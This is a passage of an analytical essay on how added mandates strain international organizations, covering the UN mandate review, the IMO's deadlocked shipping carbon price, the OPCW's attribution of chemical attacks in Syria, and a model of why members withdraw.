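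The officials also measured duplication indirectly, by checking how often several offices cite the same mandate in their budgets. This happens for about half the mandates in development work and a third in peace and security. It is only a sign of possible duplication, because offices may have good reasons to share a task. About 50 citations referred to mandates that appear inactive, including the Millennium Development Goals, which set targets for 2015. The clearest finding is that more than 85% of active mandates contain no instruction on when to review or stop them.

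In *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review*, the blogger casquebleu argues that obsolete mandates already disappear without any special effort, because most existing mandates are less than ten years old. The review's own data weaken this argument. More than half of the Assembly's recurring resolutions since 2010 were over 80% identical to the previous version, and more than 30% of the subjects the Assembly addressed in 1990 still had resolutions in 2024, so many of the recent mandates are probably old ones with a new date. The blogger also warns that a review can turn into a bitter negotiation in which every mandate has defenders. This warning has more support, since an earlier review, begun in 2006, went through mandates one by one and achieved little.

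Guterres's officials proposed that members stop ordering new tasks unless they provide money or cut another task to make room. Members instead adopted a weaker resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review for an Efficient and Effective United Nations* (2026). It passed on 31 March 2026 by 168 votes to 4, with Russia, Belarus, Nicaragua and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026). Anyone proposing a new mandate must now supply a short note with its purpose, its likely cost and the existing mandates on the subject. New and renewed mandates must include a review clause. Members also agreed to pay for tasks whose costs "cannot be absorbed within existing resources". But they encouraged the Secretary-General to absorb costs "where appropriate", so they can still create unfunded tasks in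 the usual way.

The next steps have been small. In July 2026 a UN official told the United Nations' *Ad hoc Working Group on Mandate Implementation Review* (2026) that her colleagues had examined more than 600 series of reports. They thought they could combine fewer than 5% and change the frequency or format of about 10%, but every reporting requirement would stay. The official expected this to save about 700,000 words in 2026. Japan asked what share of the total that was. It is probably around 6%, since the UN published about 1,100 reports in 2024 and those to its main bodies averaged 11,300 words. New Zealand, speaking also for Canada and Australia, called the plan a slow start, while Pakistan wanted members to retire mandates only as a last resort.

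United Nations members cut the organization's budget before reducing its tasks. At the end of December 2025 they adopted a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, which largely follows a proposal to reduce funds by 15% and staffing by nearly 19%. The Secretary-General's list of inactive, duplicate and completed mandates is due at the end of December 2026, and the working group has until April 2027 to finish, so a much smaller staff has almost the same tasks for at least the first year.

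### What overloaded offices drop first

Political scientists have studied the same problem in national governments. Christoph Knill, Yves Steinebach and their colleagues use the term policy accumulation for governments' tendency to add policies faster than they remove them. When the offices that carry out these policies do not grow as fast, their staff have to choose what to neglect. The researchers call this policy triage, after the practice of sorting wounded patients by urgency.

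In interviews with officials who carry out environmental and social policy in several European countries, researchers found that offices under similar pressure differed widely in how much work they neglected. Neglect was worse where politicians could easily blame the office for failures, where the office had little chance of getting more money, and where staff felt less committed to making up the shortfall by working harder. Work with a legal deadline or an impatient applicant, such as a permit, is hard to postpone. Routine checks are easier to skip because the damage appears later and may never be traced to a missed visit. In late 2021, for example, managers at England's Environment Agency told staff to stop responding to low-impact pollution incidents because the agency lacked the money.

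International organizations meet at least the first condition for heavy triage. Members can pass an unfunded resolution and later criticize the secretariat for failing to carry it out. The secretariat cannot raise taxes but can look for donors, which pushes it towards subjects donors like. If international offices behave like national ones, a newly added issue with a ministerial summit and a reporting deadline should survive a shortage of money or staff better than routine monitoring under an old treaty. This is an inference from national agencies, and no comparable study of treaty secretariats exists yet.

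In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution to make the workload of its committee on social and human rights issues more manageable. The ISHR's *General Assembly reporting cuts to Special Procedures mandates* (2026), from a Geneva group that supports human rights defenders, examines the cuts that followed in reports from the UN's independent human rights experts. The UN monitors governments partly through these reports, and governments that dislike the monitoring have little reason to save the reports.

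An overstretched regime can also slow its work on the new issue. The World Trade Organization has hosted a dialogue on plastics pollution since November 2020, and 83 members now sponsor it. In 2026 delegations asked for a manageable pace, and the coordinators made its activities less frequent, according to EIN Presswire's *DPP co-sponsors identify priority areas*. The dialogue is voluntary and has no binding deadlines, which probably made it easy to slow down. An issue added by treaty amendment, with fixed dates and reporting duties, would be much harder to postpone.

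### Expertise

Money does not quickly solve a shortage of expertise. If a donor funds a post on machine learning, an expert on ozone chemistry cannot fill it, so the host has to recruit someone, and international recruitment is slow. The UN Secretariat aims to fill a vacancy in 120 days but often takes longer, and under the UN Charter it must consider geographical balance as well as competence. Some bodies also limit how long people can stay. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons normally employs staff for no more than seven years, so it must keep replacing specialists even when its mandate has not changed.

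Pay also limits hiring in fields where companies compete for the same people. The UN follows the Noblemaire principle, under which its salaries should be high enough to attract staff from the best-paid national civil service, in practice the US federal government. This standard leaves out technology companies, where a leading AI researcher can earn many times what a UN specialist does. Governments are now reviewing the principle. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *The UK will press for practical reforms that improve the UN's effectiveness* (2026), the British ambassador Archie Young called the review a chance to secure a "modern, fair, and sustainable" pay package, which does not necessarily mean higher pay.

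Many teams are also very small, and some activities in the UN's regular budget have as few as three staff. If each specialist has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, a host that relies on one person has a 15% chance of losing all its expertise on a subject that year. With three specialists, the chance is about 0.3%, provided they leave for unrelated reasons. A new issue can increase this risk for a core team when managers move one of its members to the new work. MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses the organizations they fund, lists "thin policy capacity" among the weaknesses that a review of mandates will not fix without new investment in expertise.

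Hosts often borrow knowledge from outside, through scientific panels, consultants or staff whom governments lend for free. Borrowing is fast and cheap, and for a subject that changes every few months it may give better advice than a permanent unit. It can also affect whose views count. In the 1990s rich countries lent the UN's peacekeeping department more than a hundred military officers. Developing countries objected that this gave the lenders too much influence, and in 1997 the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to phase the practice out. A host that borrows knowledge still needs some staff who know the subject well enough to judge the advice they receive.

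Governments have a limited supply of experts too. The UN held about 27,000 meetings in 2024, or more than a hundred for each working day. *The Next Secretary-General's Challenge to Restore Coherence and Participation*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that fewer than two dozen delegations typically take a substantive part in the technical negotiations behind much of the General Assembly's output. A rich country can send one person to the core meeting and another to the guest meeting. A small country with three diplomats has to choose, and if it chooses the guest issue, it takes no part in the core decisions. This loss doesn't appear in the host's budget, but it may make members less willing to follow rules they had no part in writing.

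### Ways to pay for a new task

A popular issue can bring in money the host would never have received otherwise, as supporters of wider mandates point out and UNDP's environment work showed, but most of the new money is earmarked. Public attention can also raise members' dues. After the COVID-19 pandemic, members of the World Health Organization agreed to increase assessed contributions until they cover half of the base budget by 2030–31. But pandemics were already part of that organization's core mission, so the case is weak evidence that an issue from outside the core mission could do the same.

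Another reply is that members can require a cost estimate before they adopt a task. The 2026 resolution moves in this direction by requiring a note on costs alongside the proposal, instead of an estimate shortly before the vote. By May the working group had written a template for the note, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Walk the Talk* (2026) called the Assembly's autumn committee meetings "the first real test" of whether delegations would use it. Earlier estimates alone may not change much, because the UN has required estimates for decades and unfunded tasks multiplied anyway, and the note is only for information. The Center also found that UN departments often lobby for new mandates, and a department that wants a task has a reason to understate its cost.

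A rule that every new task must come with new money or a matching cut would be stricter, and it would prevent further decline in the flat-budget example. But the cut could fall on the core mission. As Einhorn saw at the World Bank, every task has its defenders, and the core mission may have the weakest ones, especially if it is old and draws little attention. A regime that funded a new issue by closing a dull but useful inspection programme would satisfy the rule and still damage its core mission. Members could prevent this by naming in advance the core functions that nobody may cut to make room for new tasks.

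An expiry clause is a more modest tool and perhaps easier to agree on. At present, mandates are renewed by default, so a task with no defenders can continue for years because nobody wants the argument needed to end it. If a mandate for a guest issue lapsed after five years unless members renewed and funded it, the governments that wanted the work would have to find the money.

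## How a contested issue politicizes a technical body

A regime with enough money and staff to take on a new issue can still run into trouble if the issue divides its members and politicizes work they had treated as technical. Few subjects are technical by nature. The sulphur content of ship fuel affects oil companies, shipowners and people who live near ports, but it counts as a technical question as long as governments leave it to engineers and accept their answer.

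### How the conflict spreads

A dispute over one issue can spread through a host body in four steps, starting with the arrival of new delegates and new rivalries. In a narrow technical body, the same officials from transport or health ministries meet for years and learn how far each can compromise. An issue that touches taxes, energy or war brings in officials from foreign and trade ministries, who have other disputes with one another and little stake in the body's ordinary work.

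Members then begin to vote instead of deciding by consensus. Technical bodies often avoid voting even where their rules allow it, because international rules work only if governments apply them at home, and a government that has lost a vote may refuse to do so. A split like the one at the ITU's 2012 conference in Dubai therefore alarms people who work in such bodies.

Members who expect to lose on the new issue gain a reason to hold up decisions they would otherwise approve, such as the budget or a routine rule update, until they get a concession. The losing side then begins to doubt the secretariat, whose staff drafted the texts and advised the chair. This may be the most harmful step, because an inspection report is of little use if the government it criticizes can dismiss the inspectors as partisan.

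Each step leaves evidence, but other causes can leave similar evidence.

| Step | What would show it | What could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| New rivalries and delegates | Foreign and trade officials take over from technical ones | Larger meetings because more people care about the subject |
| Votes replace consensus | Votes on matters that members used to settle without one | Votes on the guest issue alone |
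| Routine decisions become leverage | A member blocks an unrelated decision and names its price | A delay because two items share an agenda or a legal text |
| Doubts about the secretariat | Members refuse inspections or reject findings they used to accept | Angry speeches with no change in cooperation |

### A carbon price for shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that writes the rules for international shipping. Braw (2025), in *The world needs a maritime 'elite league' to combat rogue shipping*, calls the system "mostly apolitical". She quotes the IMO's 1948 founding convention, which concerns "technical matters of all kinds affecting shipping", above all safety and efficient navigation. Pollution became a major part of the IMO's work only after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled oil off Cornwall in 1967.

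The IMO took up climate change gradually. Its members passed their first resolution on carbon dioxide in 1997 and adopted efficiency standards for new ships in 2011, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework* (2026). Members approved the 2011 standards by a vote of 49 to 5, with China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia among those opposed. That vote did not end the practice of deciding by consensus, since members agreed on climate strategies in 2018 and 2023 without voting. The 2023 strategy set a target of net-zero emissions by or around 2050.

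The Net-Zero Framework was the plan for reaching that target. It combines a fuel standard that tightens over time with a charge on ships that miss it, and the money would go into a fund for cleaner shipping. The Maritime Executive puts the expected revenue at $10–15 billion a year, while the IMO's annual budget is around £40 million. An organization that mostly wrote engineering standards would also raise and distribute very large sums.

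In April 2025 the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The US delegation had already walked out. In August four members of the US cabinet called the plan a tax by an "unaccountable UN organization" and threatened to retaliate if it passed (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*). Shortly before the adoption session in October, the US government listed the penalties it was considering for countries that voted in favour. They included extra port fees, a ban on their ships entering US ports, visa restrictions for crews and sanctions on officials (National Law Review, *The US Issues a Detailed Ultimatum Against International "Carbon Tax"*, 2025).

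Adoption needed a two-thirds majority, but delegates spent much of the October session arguing about procedure. Under the IMO's usual method, tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough members object. The United States and Saudi Arabia wanted explicit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect only after governments actively approve it, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. On the last day, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, a motion that needed only a simple majority.

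Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* reported that the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. According to MarineLink, China had supported the framework in April but voted for the delay, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea moved from support to abstention. Of the countries that voted yes or no, 80% had supported the framework in April, and 46% opposed the delay. Opposition to the delay is only a rough guide to support for adoption, since Singapore, for one, asked for more time to consider the plan.

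A vote to adopt the framework might not have settled the matter either, because states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a decision by objecting in writing, as The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* explains. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of that tonnage, and American port fees based on a ship's flag would have hurt them badly. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, said he had never experienced such a meeting there in 28 years, according to AFP's *UN regulator says shipping still wants to decarbonize* (2025).

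### The talks resume

The United States has left several other UN bodies, but it stayed in the IMO and argued its case there. In March 2026 it made a formal submission asking members to abandon the framework. According to Ship & Bunker's *US Calls for Mandatory Phaseout of EU ETS in Formal IMO Submission* (2026), it also demanded that any replacement use explicit acceptance and that governments end their regional carbon schemes. Its main target was the European Union's emissions trading system, so the dispute now included the EU's own climate law.

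The chair of the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates shipping in US foreign trade, joined the American delegation for the committee's spring session. Schuler (2026), in *FMC Chair Joins U.S. Opposition to IMO Carbon Plan With Warning*, notes that the Coast Guard and the State Department usually lead these talks and that the commission had played no visible part before. In her statement, the chair cited the commission's power to bar foreign ships from US ports.

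Members were still almost evenly divided. *Progress with Net Zero Framework*, from the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA), counts 55 countries for the framework in the spring and 51 for reopening or weakening it. The committee passed the dispute to a working group, whose November meeting had nearly 1,400 registered participants but ended without an agreed text. Several delegations now argued that the relevant treaty annex could not contain mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

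The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and used the day set aside for the adoption vote to continue its regular session. Members approved the outline of a new package. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) compares it with the old framework, which had two tiers of emissions targets. The outline has a single tier that splits into two at an unspecified date. Companies could also meet their obligations by investing in clean shipping projects, and they might earn a return on the money. The rules would start in 2029 at the earliest, with compliance from 2030.

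Dominguez defended the decision not to vote. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that he thought forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the later work on guidelines and fuel certification. He has a point, since those tasks need cooperation from the states that would have lost the vote. But this caution also means weaker rules and a later start for the new issue.

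### What happened to the IMO's other rules

The clearest harm outside climate policy is a delay to an air pollution rule. The legal package before the October 2025 session also contained a new emission control area in the North-East Atlantic and changes to the collection of fuel data (Bureau Veritas, 2025), and the adjournment stopped all of it. Members adopted the control area in spring 2026, and it will enter into force on 1 September 2027. IMO amendments of this kind typically take about 16 months from adoption to entry into force, so adoption in October 2025 would have brought it into force around the end of February 2027. The dispute delayed the rule by roughly six months. Ships in the area must use fuel with no more than 0.10% sulphur, which reduces lung cancer, heart disease and childhood asthma, so even a short delay probably affects people's health.

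The control area, however, got stuck because it shared a legal text with the carbon price, not because anyone was using it as leverage, and members passed it at the next regular session. IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026) lists the other business of that meeting, including a strategy on plastic litter, amendments on ballast water and a decision to develop a binding agreement on the invasive species that ships carry on their hulls. The December session also produced new rules for engines and oil tankers from July 2028, according to the Greek business site newmoney's *Ο Διεθνής Ναυτιλιακός Οργανισμός (ΙΜΟ) βάζει στο τραπέζι νέο πλαίσιο* (2026).

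The case that the dispute harmed safety rules is even weaker, because a separate Maritime Safety Committee handles those rules and the October package dealt only with air pollution. Delegates and staff spent two extra weeks on the working group in the autumn of 2026, which may have done harm that a list of adopted rules wouldn't show, but that harm would come from diluted attention rather than politicization.

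American criticism of the organization has been severe. In his 2026 speech to the UN General Assembly, President Trump accused an "obscure UN body" of trying to set up a carbon tax "secretly". But so far his government has not ignored IMO rules or rejected the IMO's technical findings, and it still submits proposals. When Dominguez said at the end of the spring session that "we have to rebuild trust" (The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net Zero Framework*), he was addressing the members.

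### Naming the users of chemical weapons

A dispute over chemical attacks in Syria reached the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The organization carries out the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. Its inspectors verify the destruction of stockpiles, visit chemical plants and investigate alleged attacks. Until 2018 they could report that someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who had used them. A joint OPCW-UN team had named users until Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in November 2017.

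In March 2018 someone used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed Russia. A chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma followed in April. Britain and 11 other countries then requested a special session of all OPCW members, the first at a member's request since 2002. OPCW (2018) lists 30 countries that supported the British draft decision. Almost all were in Europe or allied to the United States, and none were in Africa or Latin America.

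The decision assigned the OPCW's staff to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Members defeated five amendments and then adopted it by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments. The yes votes were 77% of those cast for or against, above the required two-thirds.

AOL's *Chemical weapons watchdog given extra powers after UK pressure* (2018) reported Russia's argument that attribution "goes beyond the mandate of the OPCW". The Russian delegation compared the organization to a sinking ship. In November 2018 Russia and China proposed a group to review the decision and opposed the 2019 budget, which included money for the new investigators. Members rejected the proposal and passed the budget by 99 votes to 27. They had usually agreed on budgets by consensus, so the conflict had spread to a routine decision. Opposing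 the budget gave Russia no leverage, because it also needed only a two-thirds majority to pass.

The new team reported in 2020 that the Syrian Air Force had carried out three attacks in March 2017, and in April 2021 it attributed a fourth attack to the same force. Later that month, after talks on a consensus text had failed, members again held a vote and suspended Syria's voting rights (Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*).

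Russia then lost its place on the OPCW's 41-seat governing council. In 2023 it fell one vote short of the 66 it needed, and in November 2026 it received 46 votes while Poland got 117 and Estonia 111, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*, 2026). Russia's envoy complained that a single military and political bloc now holds more than a third of the seats. Whether or not that complaint is fair, a government with no seat has less reason to accept the council's decisions.

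### Whether attribution was a new issue

Russia's argument about the mandate has some basis. No article of the convention expressly gives the OPCW's staff the power to name a guilty government, and the members created the task by majority decision instead of amending the treaty. OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the text of the decision, recalls that the Security Council has primary responsibility for peace and security. An accusation of chemical warfare can lead to sanctions or air strikes, so it has far greater political consequences than counting shells at a depot.

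The argument for treating attribution as part of the core mission is stronger. The convention bans the use of chemical weapons, and its members set up the OPCW to make sure governments comply. The convention's verification annex already required inspectors investigating an attack to report any information that might identify the origin of the weapons. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's director-general, told the session that no mechanism existed to hold users fully accountable, as UN News (2018) reported. Attribution was therefore a new task in an area the OPCW already covered.

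This makes the OPCW an imperfect example of a regime taking on an issue from outside its field. The case suggests that a new task within a technical body's own field may also politicize it, if the result is an accusation against a powerful member or its ally.

### Whether weapons inspections suffered

The OPCW's largest job, overseeing the destruction of declared chemical weapons, continued after the 2018 attribution vote. The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it under OPCW inspection in July 2023. Russia had finished in 2017, before the dispute, so it could not protest by delaying destruction.

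The best evidence of harm comes from Syria. Its government refused to deal with the attribution team, and from April 2021, the month it lost its voting rights, it kept a leading OPCW expert out of the country. That stalled talks about gaps in its weapons declaration for more than two years. The timing fits the claim that attribution damaged inspections, but the declaration had been incomplete since 2014, and a government with hidden weapons has reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not they assign blame for attacks.

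Access improved after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. OPCW (2026) reported that more than 100 locations may have been connected to the old weapons programme and that its staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025. Inspectors and the new Syrian authorities have since found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons.

A shortage of money now threatens this work. Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. She planned to pause operations in December. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) adds that by October the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million dues. If it has paid nothing more,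 it owes €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the gap. The United States co-sponsored the 2018 attribution decision, so its arrears are very unlikely to be a protest against that decision.

### The claim to be technical

*Why International Organizations Hate Politics* (2021), by the political scientists Maertens and Louis, begins with a remark they kept hearing from international officials: "We don't do politics!" They argue that this is never quite true, because international organizations make political choices when they decide which problems matter and what governments should do about them. Officials and delegates make such choices look technical by citing experts, reducing problems to numbers and putting off disputes. Maertens and Louis call this depoliticization and treat it as a political activity.

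One example is the UN Environment Programme, which sends scientists to assess environmental damage after wars. A director said that governments accepted the programme more readily because it was "less political". Yet in its 2003 report on Afghanistan, the programme called for strong environmental authorities, and in its 2007 report on Sudan, it recommended investing in environmental management to support peace in Darfur.

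Politicization may have no clear starting point, and the histories of the IMO and the OPCW support this view. In 1959 IMO members left Liberia and Panama off the first Maritime Safety Committee, although the treaty reserved most of its seats for the largest shipowning nations. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960 that this broke the treaty. In 2002 the United States requested a special session of the OPCW, which dismissed the director-general, José Bustani. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

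The objection weakens any claim that a guest issue brought politics to a host for the first time, but it does less to weaken the claim that a guest issue can make a host work less well. A shared belief that the work is technical lets a government accept an inspection or a fuel rule without seeming to give in to a rival, even if the belief is partly false. An analyst can measure changes in how members behave, such as how often they vote or whether they let inspectors in. Maertens and Louis themselves cite research by Liesbet Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Gary Marks that supports the traditional view that specialized, scientific organizations are less vulnerable to harm from political attacks.

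Open conflict also has benefits. Maertens and Louis point out that organizations that avoid public argument conceal their choices and biases, which makes them harder to hold to account. Quiet consensus also tends to suit governments that are content with slow progress. Pacific island states had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions and already regarded the Net-Zero Framework as a compromise. Tuvalu has threatened to take its case to the International Court of Justice, and its government would probably not see a return to quiet meetings as an improvement.

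### Conflict that would have arrived anyway

Dominguez blames outside events for much of the IMO's trouble. He told reporters in December 2026 that changes of government, new policy priorities and unexpected wars had all affected its work. The record partly supports him. Members agreed on their 2018 climate strategy during Trump's first term, so the issue had not always caused a rupture there. The committee has also had to deal with conflict unrelated to carbon. In spring 2026 it condemned attacks on merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which it would have had to address even if it had never discussed carbon.

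Consensus over Syria had broken down at the OPCW before members took up the question of who was responsible for chemical attacks. In November 2016 the governing council voted, over Russian opposition, to condemn Syria's use of chemical weapons. The invasion of Ukraine probably explains most of Russia's defeats at the OPCW, since Russia also lost its seats on the councils of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 2022 and the International Maritime Organization in 2023, and neither body had investigated chemical attacks.

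Wider conflict between governments cannot explain all of the disruption. At the IMO, the same delegates passed rules on ballast water in the same week that they deadlocked over carbon, so hostility between governments was not enough to stop the organization's work. The American threats were aimed at one proposal. The OPCW budget vote came more than three years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the dispute was about money for the attribution team. The evidence fits an account in which rivalry between powers comes from outside the technical body, while the new issue gives governments something specific to fight over and so affects how much of the body's work the rivalry disrupts.

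### Keeping the dispute away from routine work

Giving the contested issue its own committee can limit the damage. The IMO did this in spring 2026, and the rest of the original committee's agenda went ahead. This helps only partly, because the full membership still has to adopt whatever the new committee produces. The extra meetings also add to the strain on small delegations.

Separate legal texts are a simpler safeguard. If the North-East Atlantic control area had been in its own resolution in October 2025, members could have adopted it before the adjournment with little extra paperwork.

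Separation within the secretariat is harder. The OPCW's attribution team is distinct from the inspectors who visit chemical plants, and a government that objects to the team could in principle still cooperate with the inspectors. Syria's behaviour suggests that an accused government may not distinguish between them, since both answer to the same director-general. Voluntary funding could keep attribution work out of budget fights, but then the governments that want an accusation would be funding the team. Voluntary funding doesn't guarantee continuity either, since the December pause covers activities partly funded that way.

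Members could also settle the rules for accepting a decision before they know who will win. After the October vote, Dominguez complained to Lloyd's List of "too much emphasis on procedures", which he considered already clear. But the argument over tacit and explicit acceptance suggests that clear rules are not enough when a large member expects to lose. Members might do better to agree in advance that nobody may reopen the procedure once a text is up for adoption, although the government that most needs to be bound has the least reason to agree.

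## How a new issue can push members to withdraw

The United States opposed the shipping carbon price while remaining in the IMO, but it has left other bodies whose work it came to dislike. When a member leaves, the organization loses that member's dues, experts and commitment to the rules, which can harm its core mission as well as its work on the new issue. Governments often blame added issues when they leave, though that is not always their real reason.

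### When leaving pays

A member gains by staying as long as

*c* + *g* − *d* ≥ *o*

where *c* is what the host's core work is worth to it, *g* what the guest issue is worth, *d* its dues and *o* what it would have outside. The gap between the two sides is the member's surplus.

Suppose a host has a budget of 100. One large member pays 25, values the core work at 30 and would get nothing if it left, so its surplus is 5. The other members then add a guest issue that this member values at −8, counting its share of the cost. Its surplus falls to −3, so it does better by leaving. If it leaves, the others must raise their combined payments from 75 to 100, a third more, to restore the budget.

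That increase can drive out other members. A member that paid 9 now owes 12, and if its surplus was only 2, it leaves too. The remaining members, who originally paid 66 in total, then have to cover 100. Each departure raises what the remaining members owe unless the host cuts its budget.

The other members would do better to cut the large member's dues by 3 so that it stays, since they would lose 25 if it left. But only the large member knows how much it dislikes the new issue. If the true figure is −4, its surplus is still 1 and it would stay, yet it has reason to claim −8 and threaten to leave to get the cut. If the others give in once, they should expect more such threats.

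A guest issue can also drive out a member that doesn't object to it. In the earlier model of staff effort, core output fell by 29% when members rewarded guest and core results equally. If the large member's benefit from the core work falls by the same share, from 30 to about 21, its surplus drops to about −4.

Whether a member withdraws also depends on how it would fare outside the regime. If ports around the world charged every ship for its emissions, a country that left the IMO would lose its vote and still pay about the same. This may be one reason the United States stayed to fight the carbon price.

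### Letting members opt in

Members can avoid some departures by making the guest issue optional. The large member then declines to take part, and its surplus returns to 5. Suppose the guest issue has its own budget of 10. The others have to cover the 2.5 that the large member would have paid, instead of the 27.5 they would need if it left the host. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization, for example, lets groups of its members set up "partial agreements" and pay for the work themselves.

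| Situation of the large member | Surplus if it stays | Value outside | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the guest issue | 5 | 0 | Stay |
| Guest issue binds every member | −3 | 0 | Leave |
| Guest issue is optional | 5 | 0 | Stay |
| Guest issue costs it 8 wherever it is | −3 | −8 | Stay |
| No view on the guest issue, but core output falls by 29% | −4 | 0 | Leave |
| Guest issue binds all, along with a second new issue worth 4 to it | 1 | 0 | Stay |

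Optional participation suits some issues better than others. With pollution, the governments most likely to opt out are often those that pollute most, and they still benefit from the cleaner air that others pay for. The rules may also affect countries that opt out. For example, ratifying the IMO treaty annex on air pollution is optional, but governments that have ratified it apply it to every foreign ship in their ports. Opting out also doesn't keep the regime's original work from being diluted, since the same staff may still handle both issues.

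### Leaving in part

A member can also stay and withhold some of its dues. In the example, the large member would be as well off as outside if it held back only 3, and holding back 8 would restore its old surplus. Either way, the host loses much less than 25. But withholding breaks a legal duty and can begin without warning, while most organizations require six months to a year of notice before a member leaves, which gives the host time to plan. To discourage withholding, the UN Charter takes away a country's vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach two years of dues.

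Other partial exits cost no money directly. The United States has for years blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body. Firmin notes in *Civil Society's Reform Vision Gains Urgency as the USA Abandons UN Institutions* that in 2025 the United States also walked out of talks on a global tax treaty and stopped cooperating with the UN Human Rights Council. Of these, walking out of talks on a new subject probably harms the host regime least, because the member is in effect opting out of that subject without permission. Blocking judges, by contrast, stops work that the other members still want.

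### How often members leave

The fullest record of withdrawals is von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), which counts 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. Their *Exiting an international organization*, in Good Authority, reports that 127 countries have withdrawn from at least one organization, but members have left only 90 of the 534 organizations in the data. Another 101 exits were suspensions, in which the other members shut a country out.

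A government is more likely to leave when its views have moved away from those of the other members. It is also more likely to leave when its power is declining, because it expects to bargain from a weaker position later. Populist governments complain more about international organizations but don't leave them at a higher rate. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that organizations with more authority don't lose more members, although other researchers have found that they do. This disagreement matters because a guest issue often gives its host more authority.

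None of these findings isolates the effect of taking on a new issue, because a government's views can also diverge from those of other members when voters at home elect a different party.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that about 90% of threats to withdraw are not carried out. The share may be lower for regional organizations, for which *Between Crisis and Revival* counts more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits since 1945. The figures are hard to compare because some governments leave without threatening first, and researchers must decide which angry speeches count as threats.

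Two-thirds of withdrawals are attempts to negotiate change, and some of the clearest successes come before a member has left. In 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services charge one another. He won lower costs for the United States and cancelled the departure. That dispute was about the union's core work, not a new issue. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas stress that exit alone rarely leads to deep reform.

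About half of the countries that withdraw later return to the same organization. The two scholars put the share at 40% in an earlier article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024). Both figures may be too low, because countries that left recently have had less time to return.

The same article tests whether withdrawals cause organizations to shut down. Of 532 organizations, 136 had ceased to operate by 2014. On average, a withdrawal made no clear difference to the risk of closure. The risk was about five times as high after a founding member left, but founders may leave because the organization is already failing. The United States and Brazil dropped out of the International Tin Council in 1982, when demand for tin was falling, and the council closed in 1990 after failing to hold up the price.

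In von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's models, organizations were less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. The estimate is too extreme to take literally, probably because no organization in the sample died in the year after such a departure. Of the 51 that lost a powerful member, five eventually died. Broad scope had no clear effect on the risk of death in these models, although earlier research by Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organizations with broad mandates were more likely to die.

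A regime can survive withdrawals and still be weakened by them. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries followed by 2017. Rising dues could explain why those eight left, as in the model, but they may instead have shared Britain's low opinion of the organization.

A departure can also help the host, because the member that leaves is often the one that disagreed most. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that members of the World Health Organization might not have agreed on a pandemic treaty in 2025 if the United States had still been part of the negotiations. But the organization lost American money and knowledge.

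### The United States and the International Labour Organization

The victors of the First World War created the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919 to improve working conditions. Each country sends delegates from its government, its employers and its workers, who vote independently. The main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, therefore had its own voice there, and its president, George Meany, was strongly anti-communist.

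In 1970 the ILO's director-general appointed a Soviet citizen as one of his assistants, and Congress withheld part of the American dues. The ILO's annual conference condemned Israel in 1974 for racial discrimination and violations of union rights, without first asking any expert body to examine the charges. In June 1975 the conference admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) as an observer, and the American delegates walked out.

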